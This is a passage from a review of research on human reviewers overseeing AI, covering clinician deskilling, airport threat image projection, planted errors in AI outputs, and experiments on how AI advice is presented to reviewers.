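Detection rates may also not measure the most important part of the skill, which is finding dangerous growths. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, report that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suspect that the boxes draw attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so the gap more likely comes from differences between the patients.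 That is plausible, since the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random.

The Norwegian and Japanese results make it less likely that a few months with AI cause a large, lasting loss of skill in experienced endoscopists, but they do not rule out a temporary drop like the one in Poland. None of the three studies followed doctors who used AI for every procedure over several years, the situation many permanent reviewers will be in.

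### A year in radiation oncology

Endoscopy records show whether detection changed, but not what doctors began to do differently. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians' work changed during the first year of an AI planning system at a five-site North American hospital group. The system proposes a plan for delivering radiation to a tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and clinicians review and adjust it. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, who work out the dose plans. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched participants think aloud as they worked.

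By the hospital's own measures, the system made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But a dosimetrist who used to prepare three or four candidate plans by hand now often prepared only one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior oncologist said "my intuition is rusting", explaining that poor plans now felt wrong less often. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. Some clinicians doubted themselves when they disagreed with the system. They were more careful with rare or complex cases, although less experienced staff sometimes trusted the system with those too.

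These observations suggest that people may first consider fewer alternatives, then approve plans faster, and only later notice that they find the task harder without AI. In the meantime, a hospital that tracks speed and plan quality would see nothing wrong. The study also suggests monitoring signs such as approvals within seconds or unedited plans.

The study cannot show how much skill anyone lost, because it had no comparison group and nobody had tested the clinicians' unaided planning before the system arrived. In one workshop, a couple of dosimetrists took longer than they used to when they made a plan without AI, but this was an informal exercise. Preparing fewer alternatives may also be a sensible response to a good first proposal. The participants' sense that their skills had declined is informative because they know the work well, but people can misjudge their own abilities, and some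 participants feared for their jobs.

### Keeping the skill

The most common proposal is regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. In a neighbouring letter, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend such sessions for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the AI's boxes instead of polyps. Some clinicians in the radiation study already practised on their own initiative. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another had colleagues predict the system's output before running it, with a free coffee for whoever came closest.

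Ehsan and colleagues did not measure whether these habits preserved skill. Participants in a later workshop designed monthly drills without AI, but only discussed how the drills would work. The colonoscopy studies did not test the remedy either, because none compared doctors who regularly worked unaided with doctors who always had AI. The Polish doctors worked without AI on many days and their unaided detection still fell, so if AI was the cause, ordinary work with the software switched off was not enough to prevent the decline. Where AI improves detection, doctors who practise without it on real patients will also detect less, which is an argument for simulation.

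There is even less evidence for rotation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving reviewers between tasks, and a hospital could similarly move doctors between posts with and without AI. The Norwegian trial is the closest to a test of this. Its doctors returned to unaided work after months with the software and performed about as well as before. But they all went through these stages in the same order, and the trial did not compare rotation with continuous use of the software.

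Periodic tests could reveal a loss of skill, but they would not prevent one unless somebody acted on the results. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want structured assessments of trainees. The Polish study shows that such an audit is feasible for a group of doctors, but it would be nearly useless for an individual over a few months. An auditor would need about 800 of the doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before the change and 800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. Testing doctors on recorded cases with known answers would give a faster result. No study has yet shown that regular testing keeps reviewers' unaided skill from declining.

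Partway through the year, Ehsan and colleagues tried one remedy, adding a display to the planning system that showed who had made which decisions in earlier cases, when and why. Clinicians said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less inclined to follow it blindly, and some said it sharpened their manual skills. Managers could not see the records, which probably made clinicians more willing to explain their disagreements. The researchers did not compare clinicians with and without the display, or test anyone's unaided planning afterwards.

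## Airport X-ray screening with planted test images

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work by adding pictures of weapons and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. This produces long records of how often screeners catch the planted threats. In the main studies, screeners judged the images themselves rather than checking an AI system's verdict. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) expects automation to shift screeners' role towards overseeing systems and resolving complex alarms.

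### The screener's task

For each bag, the screener decides whether the X-ray image looks harmless or whether a colleague should check the bag, for example by searching it by hand. Guns, knives and homemade bombs vary widely in shape and material, and other items can cover them in the image. At the airport studied in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), screeners had at most 20 seconds per bag to make this decision and to mark and classify any prohibited article. They took less than four seconds on average.

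European rules limit continuous X-ray screening at checkpoints to 20 minutes. The screener then takes a 10-minute break or switches to another task, such as searching bags or helping passengers prepare their bags. An airport security expert told Buser and colleagues that the limit probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

### How a planted test works

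The technique is called threat image projection. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, describe how it works:

1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray pictures of threats, taken in advance.
2. Software selects a passenger's bag at random and blends one of these pictures into its X-ray image.
3. The screener either reports a threat, by pressing a button or marking the spot, or lets the bag pass.
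4. A message reveals the test and says whether the screener found the threat.
5. The system records the result, the time, and how long the image was on the screen.

At the airport in the 2023 study, staff then screened the real bag again for security reasons. Airports typically add test threats to 1–4% of images, according to Buser.

Planted test images make threats appear more often, which should counteract the prevalence effect. They also give screeners feedback that the job would otherwise lack, because very few passengers carry bombs. This feedback concerns only threats, unlike feedback after every decision, which Caruso and colleagues found to enlarge the prevalence effect.

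Airports also use the results to measure screeners' performance. Under European rules, screeners whose hit rate on the tests falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an exam before they return to X-ray work.

### What the scores measure

Test images measure screeners' performance fairly only if they resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 test images from a European airport. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the software had placed the threat badly, so that it seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners rated 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was among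 loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

Such flaws probably inflate the hit rate, because a screener can notice that something looks artificial without recognising a weapon, and a badly hidden weapon is easy to find. Screeners might also start looking for the flaws instead of for threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest placing more of the threats inside bags. An airport can also replace the whole image with one that staff have prepared and checked, but only where the screener cannot see the real bag. Buser adds that prepared images of harmless bags would let airports measure false alarms, which most current systems cannot do.

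Even imperfect tests seem to measure screeners' ability to detect real threats. Buser compared four years of one airport's test results with 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry actual prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores on the planted images were more likely to catch these items. Overall, screeners caught 79.5% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Results may be much worse elsewhere, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners.

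Comparing individual screeners takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in their scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Buser found that about 100 tests per screener give a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, and recommends at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 takes about 170 tests, because the number of tests needed for a reliability r is proportional to r/(1 − r), which rises from 2.33 to 4. With threats in 2.9% of images, as at this airport, a screener would see about 5,900 bags before completing 170 tests.

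The tests also became less reliable over time, so a reliability of 0.7 took 92 tests per screener in the first half-year but 205 in the eighth. Screeners' scores differed less because the average hit rate had risen, probably because they had learned to recognise the pictures. Buser advises airports to replace some of the pictures regularly, for example 10% a year.

### Whether planted threats help people find real ones

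In a simulated baggage search by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained a target and 30% when only 1% did (cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

Trained screeners show the effect too. In another study by Wolfe's group, newly trained airport officers examined five sets of bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Practice could explain part of the improvement, since the fourth set came late in the session. Experienced mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers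 can miss breast cancer cases*, an article about research by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe.

How often each threat appears may matter, as well as the overall rate. Players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Even an airport that tests often will show each weapon very rarely if it spreads its tests over a large library.

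Researchers have found the prevalence effect hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these bursts also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread planted targets through the task, much as airports do. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, followed by feedback. The others got a burst of 50 displays, half with a T. Both methods improved detection of the ordinary targets, and neither raised false alarms, which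 were already very rare.

Later experiments used two targets, T and O, to test whether practice on one helped with the other. Students got better at finding a target only if it appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted target. In that experiment, the overall hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

This is a serious limitation of planting errors, because the worst faults may be ones nobody has thought to plant. But the letters were deliberately as different as possible. In Wolfe's baggage experiment, planted guns and knives helped people find other guns and knives, so a planted item need not match the real one exactly.

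The planted displays also made targets much more common than airport tests do. In the first experiment, the 50 extra targets raised the target rate from 10% to 25%, whereas airport tests raise it from almost nothing to a few per cent. The benefit at an airport could therefore be smaller. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging.

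It is less clear whether the benefit depends on feedback. In the final experiment, some students received no feedback on the planted displays, but their hit rate still rose for the target that the researchers planted more often. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted displays work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback because students who received it scored 75.1% overall, against 68.0% for the rest. But those scores include displays from a block without planted targets, and the advantage did not differ reliably between the blocks, so the students who received feedback may simply have been better at the task.

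Having two people check each case is another way to catch more of the rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets into a breast-screening task did not improve the hit rate over this double checking.

### Testing the 20-minute rule

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the rule in a simulation with 71 professional screeners. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked for 60 minutes without stopping. Each screener did the test twice, once with threats in half the bags and once with threats in one bag in eight.

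Detection did not decline over the hour in either group. Screeners without breaks reported more distress but performed as well as the others. Hit and false alarm rates were both lower when threats were rarer, which is consistent with a higher decision threshold. However, even the lower threat rate, one bag in eight, was far higher than in a real airport, and nobody's safety depended on the answers.

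Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month field study at an international airport, where screeners worked in a remote room near the checkpoint. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to two groups and analysed those who completed at least eight sessions. The 22 screeners in one group could work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. The 19 in the control group kept to about 20 minutes.

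The two groups had nearly identical hit rates on the planted tests, 85.5% and 85.7%. But individual screeners varied so much that the comparison has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

Within the longer sessions, performance depended on how many images the screener handled per minute. The hit rates in the table are for bags screened between noon and 2 p.m. and are calculated from the odds ratios that Buser and colleagues report. "Low", "high", "early" and "late" mean one standard deviation below or above the average. Judging by session length, "late" is probably a little over half an hour into a session.

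| Images per minute | Early in the session | Average time | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 84% | 81% |

The fall in detection was clear only under high load, where screeners missed 13% of planted threats early on and about 19% later. About 15% of images were screened at a load this high or higher. Buser and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez. At more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

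Screeners with many images got worse faster than those with few, which is the reverse of what boredom would predict. Exhaustion alone also fits poorly, because screeners became faster as the session went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues favour the explanation that people save effort by searching more quickly, without necessarily meaning to, and so report fewer threats. The airport's data did not show which rejected bags were harmless, so it is unclear from the study whether screeners needed stronger evidence before rejecting a bag or became less able to recognise threats.

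Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if studies elsewhere give similar results. The 15 screeners in the longer group who answered a survey said, on average, that about 32 minutes was ideal and that continuing became difficult after about 39. As in the long mammography sessions, screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the results do not support requiring everyone to work for 40 minutes.

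A much larger study by Latscha and colleagues examined the effect of the workplace, using 642,035 planted tests from 1,482 screeners at one European airport over two years. The same people worked both at the checkpoint, with noise and queuing passengers, and in a quiet remote room. They missed about 13% of the threats at the checkpoint. Their hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room, which means about 9% fewer misses.

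In the remote room, screeners found threats faster but spent about 0.6 seconds longer on images they wrongly let pass. This is consistent with a lower decision threshold, perhaps because nobody was waiting for the bag, but the data again did not include false alarms. The hit rate fell slightly during sessions in both places. For an average workload, the published estimates imply a drop of roughly one percentage point over 20 minutes, about equal to the remote room's advantage.

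In the 2023 study, differences between individual screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in the hit rate as time, workload, date and time of day combined. Selecting and training people well may therefore matter more than the exact length of a session.

Software that marks suspicious items could change these results. Buser and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on automation when they were busy, so high workload might lead to automation bias as well as hurried searching.

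### Planting errors in AI outputs

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a proposal by the consultant Leigh Coney to also use planted tests at banks whose staff check the work of AI agents. Coney suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI outputs, record whether reviewers catch them, and share the results anonymously with the team. Reviewers would also rate their confidence before and after checking an output, so that managers could spot cases where confidence was high but accuracy was low. The article reports no results. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planted errors, and companies use similar checks on paid raters.

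Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts shows that a planted test can expose a serious problem. But each person received only one planted command, so the experiment could not show whether repeated tests would improve attention.

Planted tests add more work when each review takes longer. A baggage screener spends a few seconds on a test. A programmer who reviews 20 code changes a day, at 15 minutes each, would spend about nine minutes a day on tests if 3% of the changes were planted. Someone would also have to write convincing faults for the tests.

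Individual scores are also unreliable when they are based on few planted errors. A reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day, with errors planted in 3%, would need about 67 working days to see 100 of them. Ten such reviewers together would see 100 in about seven days. A team could learn quickly how well it does as a whole, but would need months to identify the members who miss most.

Individual scores also make the tests a form of staff surveillance. At European airports, a screener with a low score can be taken off X-ray work until they have retrained. Coney's anonymous results would be less threatening, but managers could not use them to find out who needs help. Reviewers may accept the tests more readily if they know in advance that errors will be planted and how their scores will be used.

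Reviewers can also learn to spot the tests. A person who invents an error may write it in a different style from the AI system, much as projection software leaves a bomb floating at an odd angle. The system's own past errors would be more realistic, but reviewers could recognise those too if they were reused often. Bainbridge's worry about lost trust also applies, but revealing each test straight away should reduce it because reviewers can then tell planted errors from real ones.

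A planted error could also do harm if a reviewer approves it and it reaches a customer. At airports the threat exists only on the screen, and Anthropic likewise changed only the text that testers saw. An organisation that puts a wrong figure into a real loan application risks someone acting on it. It would be safer to show the reviewer an altered copy, keep the original unchanged, and have software block anyone from using the copy. The reviewer would still have to check the original afterwards, just as airport staff screen the real bag again.

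## Experiments on what reviewers are shown

An organisation can plant errors to measure how often reviewers miss them. It can try to reduce those misses by changing when the AI's answer appears, what explanation comes with it, how the instructions describe the task, and which cases reach a person. Most experiments on these choices lasted an hour or less, and several included far more errors than a reviewer would meet at work.

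### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors before they settle on the first explanation they think of. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people form a general impression of the AI's competence and rarely weigh each suggestion and its explanation. If so, explanations would do little to expose mistakes and might just make the AI look more competent.

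The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Each participant did the task in two randomly chosen versions. One version had no AI, and in some others the suggestion appeared at once. There were also three forcing versions. In the first, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

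| Version | Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong | When the AI was right (rough calculation) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost to wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than with no AI. It made no reliable difference to overall accuracy. The middle column, calculated from the other two, suggests that forcing made people answer correctly less often when the AI was right.

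The three forcing versions did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that best protected them from wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

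### AI first or AI second

Professionals who commit to an answer may be reluctant to change it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who saw the AI's findings either together with the X-ray or only after making a provisional decision. Those who saw the findings straight away were at greater risk of anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first opinion they saw. Those who decided first rarely revised their diagnosis when the AI disagreed. Deciding first can therefore protect reviewers from the AI's mistakes, but it can also stop them from benefiting when the AI is right.

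In the heart-sound experiment, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not provide even that protection. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The instructions said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation and giving a final answer.

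Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI first. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely, so the margin of error on this 13-point gap is about 14 percentage points. This is good evidence that making participants answer first gave no large benefit here, but weak evidence that it did harm.

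Participants who answered first did not become reliably less accurate in their unaided classifications as the AI deteriorated, but in the last three blocks their final answers were less accurate than their unaided ones. They had formed an independent judgement, as intended, but lost accuracy by switching to the AI's answer. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

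In a trial with a much better AI, it made little difference whether clinicians saw the AI's diagnoses before or after giving their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American clinicians up to six written cases in an hour, with help from a customised version of GPT-4. Once both had given their diagnoses, the AI could summarise where they agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis. Doctors who did not know the source of each answer graded it for the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

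| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

After adjustment for differences between cases and clinicians, the AI-first group scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the AI-second group (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, AI-first clinicians did 8.9% better, a statistically reliable difference.

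The 75% baseline came from the AI-second group's first answers. Having the same people answer with and without AI makes the comparison efficient, but a second look at a case might have improved some answers anyway. After clinicians saw the AI, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

An AI that answers second can also anchor on the clinician's opinion. Participants in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system with the case. The AI was instructed to disregard these answers, but its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% in the AI-first group. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined this effect in eight models and concluded that a clinician's reasoning can improve or worsen an AI's advice. The obvious precaution is to have the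 AI analyse the case before it receives the clinician's opinion, and to reveal the result afterwards.

The two medical experiments are compatible. When the AI alone scores 87%, clinicians who follow it more closely will usually do better, so there is little reason to discourage them. The heart-sound experiment tested cases where following the AI is a mistake. A hospital would need to know how often each situation arises before deciding, on accuracy alone, whether clinicians should answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. It might also have them answer first to maintain their skills, a possible benefit that Schlicker and colleagues mention but did not test.

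### Explanations and warnings

An explanation could help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong answer, or make the wrong answer more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three formats of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Each radiologist assessed 20 cases with scans.

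| Format | Gain in accuracy over no AI (95% confidence interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
| Ranked list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list |
| Step-by-step argument | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on wrong answers only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of cases) as with the single diagnosis (30.6%).

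Some of the gain may instead come from the AI being right more often when it had to reason step by step. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical analysis that accounted for whether the AI was right. But its advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That comparison left out the cases where the format most affected the AI's answer, so it doesn't settle the question either.

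The results for the ranked list are a clearer warning. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their answer in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and 80% if the explanation was wrong too. Doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses, so a list might have been expected to keep them from settling on one. The formats contained errors on different cases, so some of the gap between them may reflect how tempting particular errors were. Even so, the result gives no reason to assume that showing more alternatives improves checking.

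An interface can warn reviewers that an answer may be wrong instead of explaining the answer. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional help from ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors did significantly worse despite their training.

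In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a warning. They gave six cases to 72 physicians trained in using AI, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice, based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The warned group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

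The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the benefit may have come from either or both. The traffic light shows the physician how three other AI systems assessed the answer, so it does more than remind them to pay attention. It will help most with mistakes those systems do not share. Half of the cases contained an error inserted by researchers, which other models may recognise more easily than errors a model makes naturally. If errors were rarer, a larger share of the red lights would be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them.

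Neither trial shows that AI is an especially harmful source of mistakes. A wrong statement in a textbook or from a colleague might have misled the same physicians just as badly. To test this, the first trial would have needed another group that received the same errors attributed to a different source. If wrong information is equally harmful whatever its source, physicians need to get better at checking all advice, not only advice from AI. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post by researchers who found that physicians could not effectively filter inaccurate advice, gives a practical reason to work on AI anyway. Nobody can regulate the advice physicians give each other, but developers can design systems that communicate uncertainty. A faulty AI system can also repeat its mistake to every physician who uses it.

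### How the task is worded

New instructions can make reviewers better at spotting faults, or just more willing to reject things. Suppose reviewers check security alerts, some of them fabricated. After their employer rewrites the instructions, their hit rate (the share of fabricated alerts they reject) rises from 50% to 71%, but their false alarm rate (the share of genuine alerts they reject) also rises, from 9% to 13%.

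A change in the decision threshold alone that raised false alarms from 9% to 13% would have raised the hit rate to about 59%, by the same bell-curve calculation as in the earlier examples. A hit rate of 71% would therefore mean that reviewers had also become better at telling the two kinds of alert apart, which someone who saw only the hit rate could not know.

Both numbers also matter for the consequences, which depend on how common fabricated alerts are.

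| Fabricated alerts per 1,000 | Extra fabricated alerts rejected | Extra genuine alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 105 | 20 |
| 100 | 21 | 36 |
| 10 | about 2 | about 40 |

The new wording looks very good in an experiment where half of the alerts are fabricated. When only 1% are fabricated, it leads reviewers to dismiss about 19 more genuine alerts for every additional fabricated one they catch. That could still be worthwhile if acting on a fabricated alert has very serious consequences, but if each genuine alert signals a real attack, it could do more harm than good.

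Reviewers can correct the same recommendations differently depending on whether they think an AI or a human made them. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts graded the same student work with identical recommended grades. Some believed an algorithm had recommended the grades, and others believed a human grader had. The "equity gap" was 22% larger among those who thought they were supervising an AI. According to Parker, experts tended to raise a grade that seemed too harsh, and did so more when they believed a machine had given it.

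The 22% is a relative difference, so the change in actual grades could be large or small. It also doesn't show which group graded better. If the recommendations were too harsh, the experts who corrected them more may have been closer to the right grade. Still, the label mattered, which it should not if reviewers judge only the work. The effect was also the opposite of automation bias, since these experts deferred less to a machine than to a person.

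An employer could hide the source until the reviewer has given a judgement, as Parker suggests for audits. That would be hard when the reviewer's whole job is to check one AI system, and it would withhold useful information if AI and human graders tend to make different mistakes.

### Which cases to send to a person

Prompts, explanations and labels can only help with cases that a person looks at. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ask which cases a person should see at all, and what the AI should tell them. They study yes-or-no decisions in which the AI gives a probability. They tested their method on a fact-checking task in which people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true.

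The method has four steps:

1. Adjust the AI's probabilities until they are calibrated, so that of all the statements it rates 70% likely to be true, 70% are true.
2. Show people these probabilities and measure how often they judge correctly at each level. The result is a curve, V(x), the accuracy of people who see the probability x.
3. Compare the curve with the AI's own accuracy, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let the AI decide where it is more accurate, and send the other cases to people.
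4. Use the shape of the curve to work out how much of the AI's assessment to show them.

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with assessments from GPT-4o. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The following example uses three points on the resulting curve, with 100 hypothetical statements at each.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Correct if the AI decides | Correct if people decide | Better choice |
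|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76 | 73 | AI |
| 57% | 57 | 64 | People |
| 81% | 81 | 79 | AI |

The AI would get 214 of the 300 right and people would get 216. If the AI decided the first and last rows and people decided the middle one, together they would get 221 right. On the full curve, the AI did better when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people did better in between.

People should see the exact probability for each statement, because seeing only an average can make them less accurate. With separate figures for the 24% and 81% statements, people are right 76% of the time on average. If they saw only the average of the two, 52.5%, they would be right about 63% of the time, as people are when shown similar figures. The curve of accuracy against the probability shown is convex, so the midpoint between any two points on it lies on or above the curve. Showing exact probabilities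 therefore never leads to lower accuracy than showing their average.

The curve may have a different shape in other settings. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true. If confident assessments made people careless enough, the curve could bend the other way, and hiding some of those assessments would improve accuracy.

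The second stage tested five arrangements on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Accuracy predicted from the first stage | Accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see its probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
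| AI decides confident cases, people the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Dividing the cases between the AI and people helped, but showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. The AI was uncertain about those cases, so its probability gave people little information. A simple version of the system, in which the AI settles the easy cases and people judge the rest without seeing its probability, did about as well as the best version.

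The predictions rest on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system selects cases or blurs its assessments. People without the AI did slightly better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for them. This error did not change which arrangement performed best.

Participants in this experiment gave the AI too little weight, and would have scored higher if they had simply followed its confident assessments. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. Statements that participants called definitely false were true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The participants were amateurs, and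 an earlier study of professional radiologists found the reverse, so an organisation would have to measure its own reviewers.

Because the curve describes people and not the AI, it can also be used to predict what happens when the AI improves, as long as people respond to the new system's probabilities in the same way. With GPT-4o, the best arrangement sent 45.5% of statements to people and was about two percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the best arrangement would send people 13.9% of statements and raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. If people decided every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Sol's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors checked involved a wrong or ambiguous official answer.

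For a permanent system, the method's main weakness is that it needs calibrated probabilities. If the incoming cases changed so that only 60% of the statements the AI rates 90% likely were true, the rule would still let the AI decide them, and no reviewer would see the mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues note that the designer can recalibrate the AI as conditions slowly shift, but this requires cases with known answers, so someone has to keep checking a sample of the automated decisions. Reviewers would also see only doubtful cases, and they would be wrong more than a third of the time on cases like the middle row of the example.

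The experiment also counts every mistake equally. In medicine or security, a missed threat may be much worse than a false alarm, and an organisation would need to account for that in the curve before setting the cut-offs. Agarwal and colleagues show how to substitute other objectives.

### When the AI gets worse without notice

Reviewers who have seen many good answers may be slow to notice when the answers get worse. After the heart-sound experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were no more likely to notice (33%) than those who saw the recommendation first (42%).

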